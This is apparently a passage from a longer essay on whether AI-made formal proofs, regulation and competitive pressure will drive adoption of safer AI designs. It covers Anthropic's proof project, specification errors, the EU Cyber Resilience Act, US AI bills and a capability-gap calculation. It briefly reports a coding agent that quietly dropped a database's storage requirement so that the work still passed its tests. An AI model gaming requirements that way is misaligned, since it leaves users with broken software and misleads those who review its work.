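In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published the largest result so far. They started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes but can miss a bug if none of those inputs triggers it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned the tests for 123 open-source libraries into proofs.

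EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, at 239 places where the tests call the libraries, the compiled program will finish normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel, a small, trusted program, checked them. The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a particular model of how Linux behaves. They don't cover other ways of calling the libraries, or wrong answers that cause no crash.

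The work took a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*), 375 times the length of seL4's proof. That comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because "this never crashes" is a much weaker property than "this does exactly what the specification says", and a longer proof isn't a better one. But Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard, which is much closer to what seL4's developers proved. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the project also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

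Proving a million lines of code correct at seL4's rate would take 1,100 person-years, which no software company would pay for, but a company might pay for weeks of computer time. AI may also make proofs easier to maintain, since agents could repair them after each change, although nobody has yet published the cost of doing this for a product that changes daily. The case against proving ordinary software correct is therefore much weaker than it was a year ago.

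### Proving the wrong thing

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The result still passed its tests. The article also describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a file always returns the original. That property is important, but a program that did no compression would have it too.

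*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) shows how AI can get the formal statement wrong. Researchers gave an AI tool a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool's formal version treated x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, if the hospital's engineers had accidentally made contradictory assumptions about their battery, a checker would have accepted a proof that any trading rule was safe.

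Tolmach and Klaus also cite a test in which leading models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. The descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code. In one case, Claude was asked to describe a particular program but in effect described the textbook version of its algorithm. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have a reason to stress how much expertise the job still needs, but the figures come from other researchers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) makes a similar point about mathematics, where readers of an AI-written proof still have to confirm that it proves the theorem they care about.

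Anthropic's project avoided much of this trouble because its specifications came from tests that people had already written, and its proofs were about the compiled programs themselves. Engineers can also connect a model to the code after the code is written. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how a team used a model of a blockchain's rule about account balances to prove the rule, and found a design bug before anyone had written the code. The team later proved that the finished C++ function matched the model.

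### What cheaper engineering leaves unsolved

Guaranteed safe AI needs this kind of work for its gatekeepers, backup controllers and proof tools, so AI could make them all cheaper. As proofs get cheaper, Ammann expects trust to shift to the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants people to spend their time auditing both.

For a power grid or a battery, that may be enough. But for an agent that handles customers' complaints, no amount of proof written by an AI would show whether the model of the customers is right. No existing test suite describes how people react to a message. AI could help to draft such a model and compare it with records of past conversations. But those records show how customers behaved with today's staff and software, and a more persuasive agent might get quite different reactions. The company would have to collect new data, which takes time however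 fast its programmers work.

Language models could probably also do much of the work of rewriting Scientist AI's training text. But LawZero would still have to train large networks to learn whether the resulting Predictor could compete with ordinary models, and even with its public funding it has far less money for computing than the leading AI companies.

Companies that build AI agents also use AI to improve them. Cheaper engineering helps a new design catch up only if it helps that design more than it helps rival designs. This is plausible for proofs, because they started out so expensive. It is harder to see why it would be true of a new training method.

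### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Regulation could make companies want a redesign even if their customers don't. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to another device or a network. Manufacturers must assess the risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and supply security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

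The Act requires security appropriate to the risk, including suitable mitigations that limit what an attacker can do, but it doesn't require CHERI, Rust or any other specific technology. Memory tagging, safer languages and prompt updates could all satisfy it, and manufacturers can assess their own compliance for most products. This resembles the American rule that made agencies buy C2 systems, which companies met by improving products they already sold.

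The long support period could still favour CHERI for some devices. Suppose a company sells 100,000 factory sensors, and each urgent security update costs it €100,000 to write, test and deliver. If CHERI prevented the need for one such update a year for five years, the company would save €500,000, or €5 per sensor. That could pay for a more expensive chip. If it sold 10 million sensors at the same cost per update, it would save only 5 cents per sensor. The real saving would probably be smaller in both cases, because a bug that lets an attacker crash the device still needs fixing, even if CHERI makes it less urgent.

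The Act therefore seems to help CHERI most where CHERI is already finding customers, in specialised devices that are costly to update. It would help CHERI much more if European standards for the Act required one of the higher levels of memory safety that ETSI is defining, at least for certain products.

### American rules for advanced AI

AI companies face weaker and less settled rules. Six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

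A company can do all of this without changing how it trains its models. Auditors could eventually prefer systems with a proven limit on some kind of harm, but they can't ask for them yet because no company sells a general agent with such a limit.

Congress has three main proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the publication Transformer, describes what they would do:

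| Proposal | Main requirement | Effect on demand for safer designs |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A federal regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Small |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Depends on what evidence the regulator accepts |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Rewards anything that reduces such harm |

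As Transformer describes them, none of the three requires a proof or a non-agentic design. All would rely heavily on evaluations, which favour the methods companies already use. But the SAFE AI Act's liability rule would help with the problem that buyers don't bear the harm. A developer that had to pay if its agent emptied a stranger's bank account would have a direct reason to buy a good guardrail, or to sell a tool that leaves payments to people.

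The approval rule in the MONITOR Act could matter more, depending on its details. If a regulator approved any model that passed a set of tests, companies would train their models to pass those tests. If it refused to approve agents for some uses without a quantified limit on harm, it would create a market for guaranteed safe AI. But such a rule could turn out like the Orange Book, whose top grades attracted few products because agencies waived their own requirements. Regulators would face the same pressure to make exceptions as long as only ordinary models could do the work.

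### Pressure not to wait

Competition also affects what companies will promise. Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause if it could not make a more capable model safe enough. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

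The argument suits Anthropic's commercial interests, but it may still be correct. Either way, it makes developers less likely to adopt any design that takes years to catch up. A company that won't promise to stop alone in an emergency is unlikely to fall behind voluntarily to try a new way of training. It could still add a guardrail, which would hardly delay it.

The pace is increasing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase. In the public version, Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders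 can't fully check the estimate.

### A design that arrives two years late

Suppose the capability of leading agents, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete, doubles every six months. A safer design would match today's agents but takes two years to build. When it is finished, its rivals will have doubled four times:

gap = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time) = 2^(24 ÷ 6) = 16

If the new design can do an hour's work on its own, its rivals can do 16 hours' work, or two working days. If capability doubled every three months instead, they could do 256 hours' work.

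Faster engineering doesn't close this gap if every developer speeds up equally. Suppose AI makes all development four times as fast. The safer design then takes six months instead of two years, but its rivals double every six weeks. They still double about four times before it is ready, so it still starts about 16 times behind.

Chip designers had the same problem at a slower pace. In *The computer at the bottom of a canal*, Allan (2026) describes the Rekursiv, a processor from the Scottish hi-fi maker Linn that checked the bounds of every memory access. Linn set up a company to build it in 1984 and shipped it in 1988. Ordinary processors improved by about 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, and at that rate a four-year delay puts a design about five times behind. Allan argues that the economics that made the Rekursiv fail have reversed. That may be true of chips, which have improved more slowly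 since 2003, but in this example AI improves far faster than chips did in the Rekursiv's day.

The example counts mainly against designs that replace the model, above all the full version of Scientist AI. A gatekeeper around someone else's agent benefits from each new model, although its rules may need updating. It also matters little that a design is 16 times behind if it can already do the whole job. A firm that needs invoices sorted gains nothing from an agent that could also run its accounts department, unless that agent is cheaper.

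A law could lengthen the doubling time. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. If the capabilities of leading agents doubled only once a year, the design that arrived two years late would be behind by a factor of four instead of 16. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and at the original rate the agents would be eight times as capable by then.
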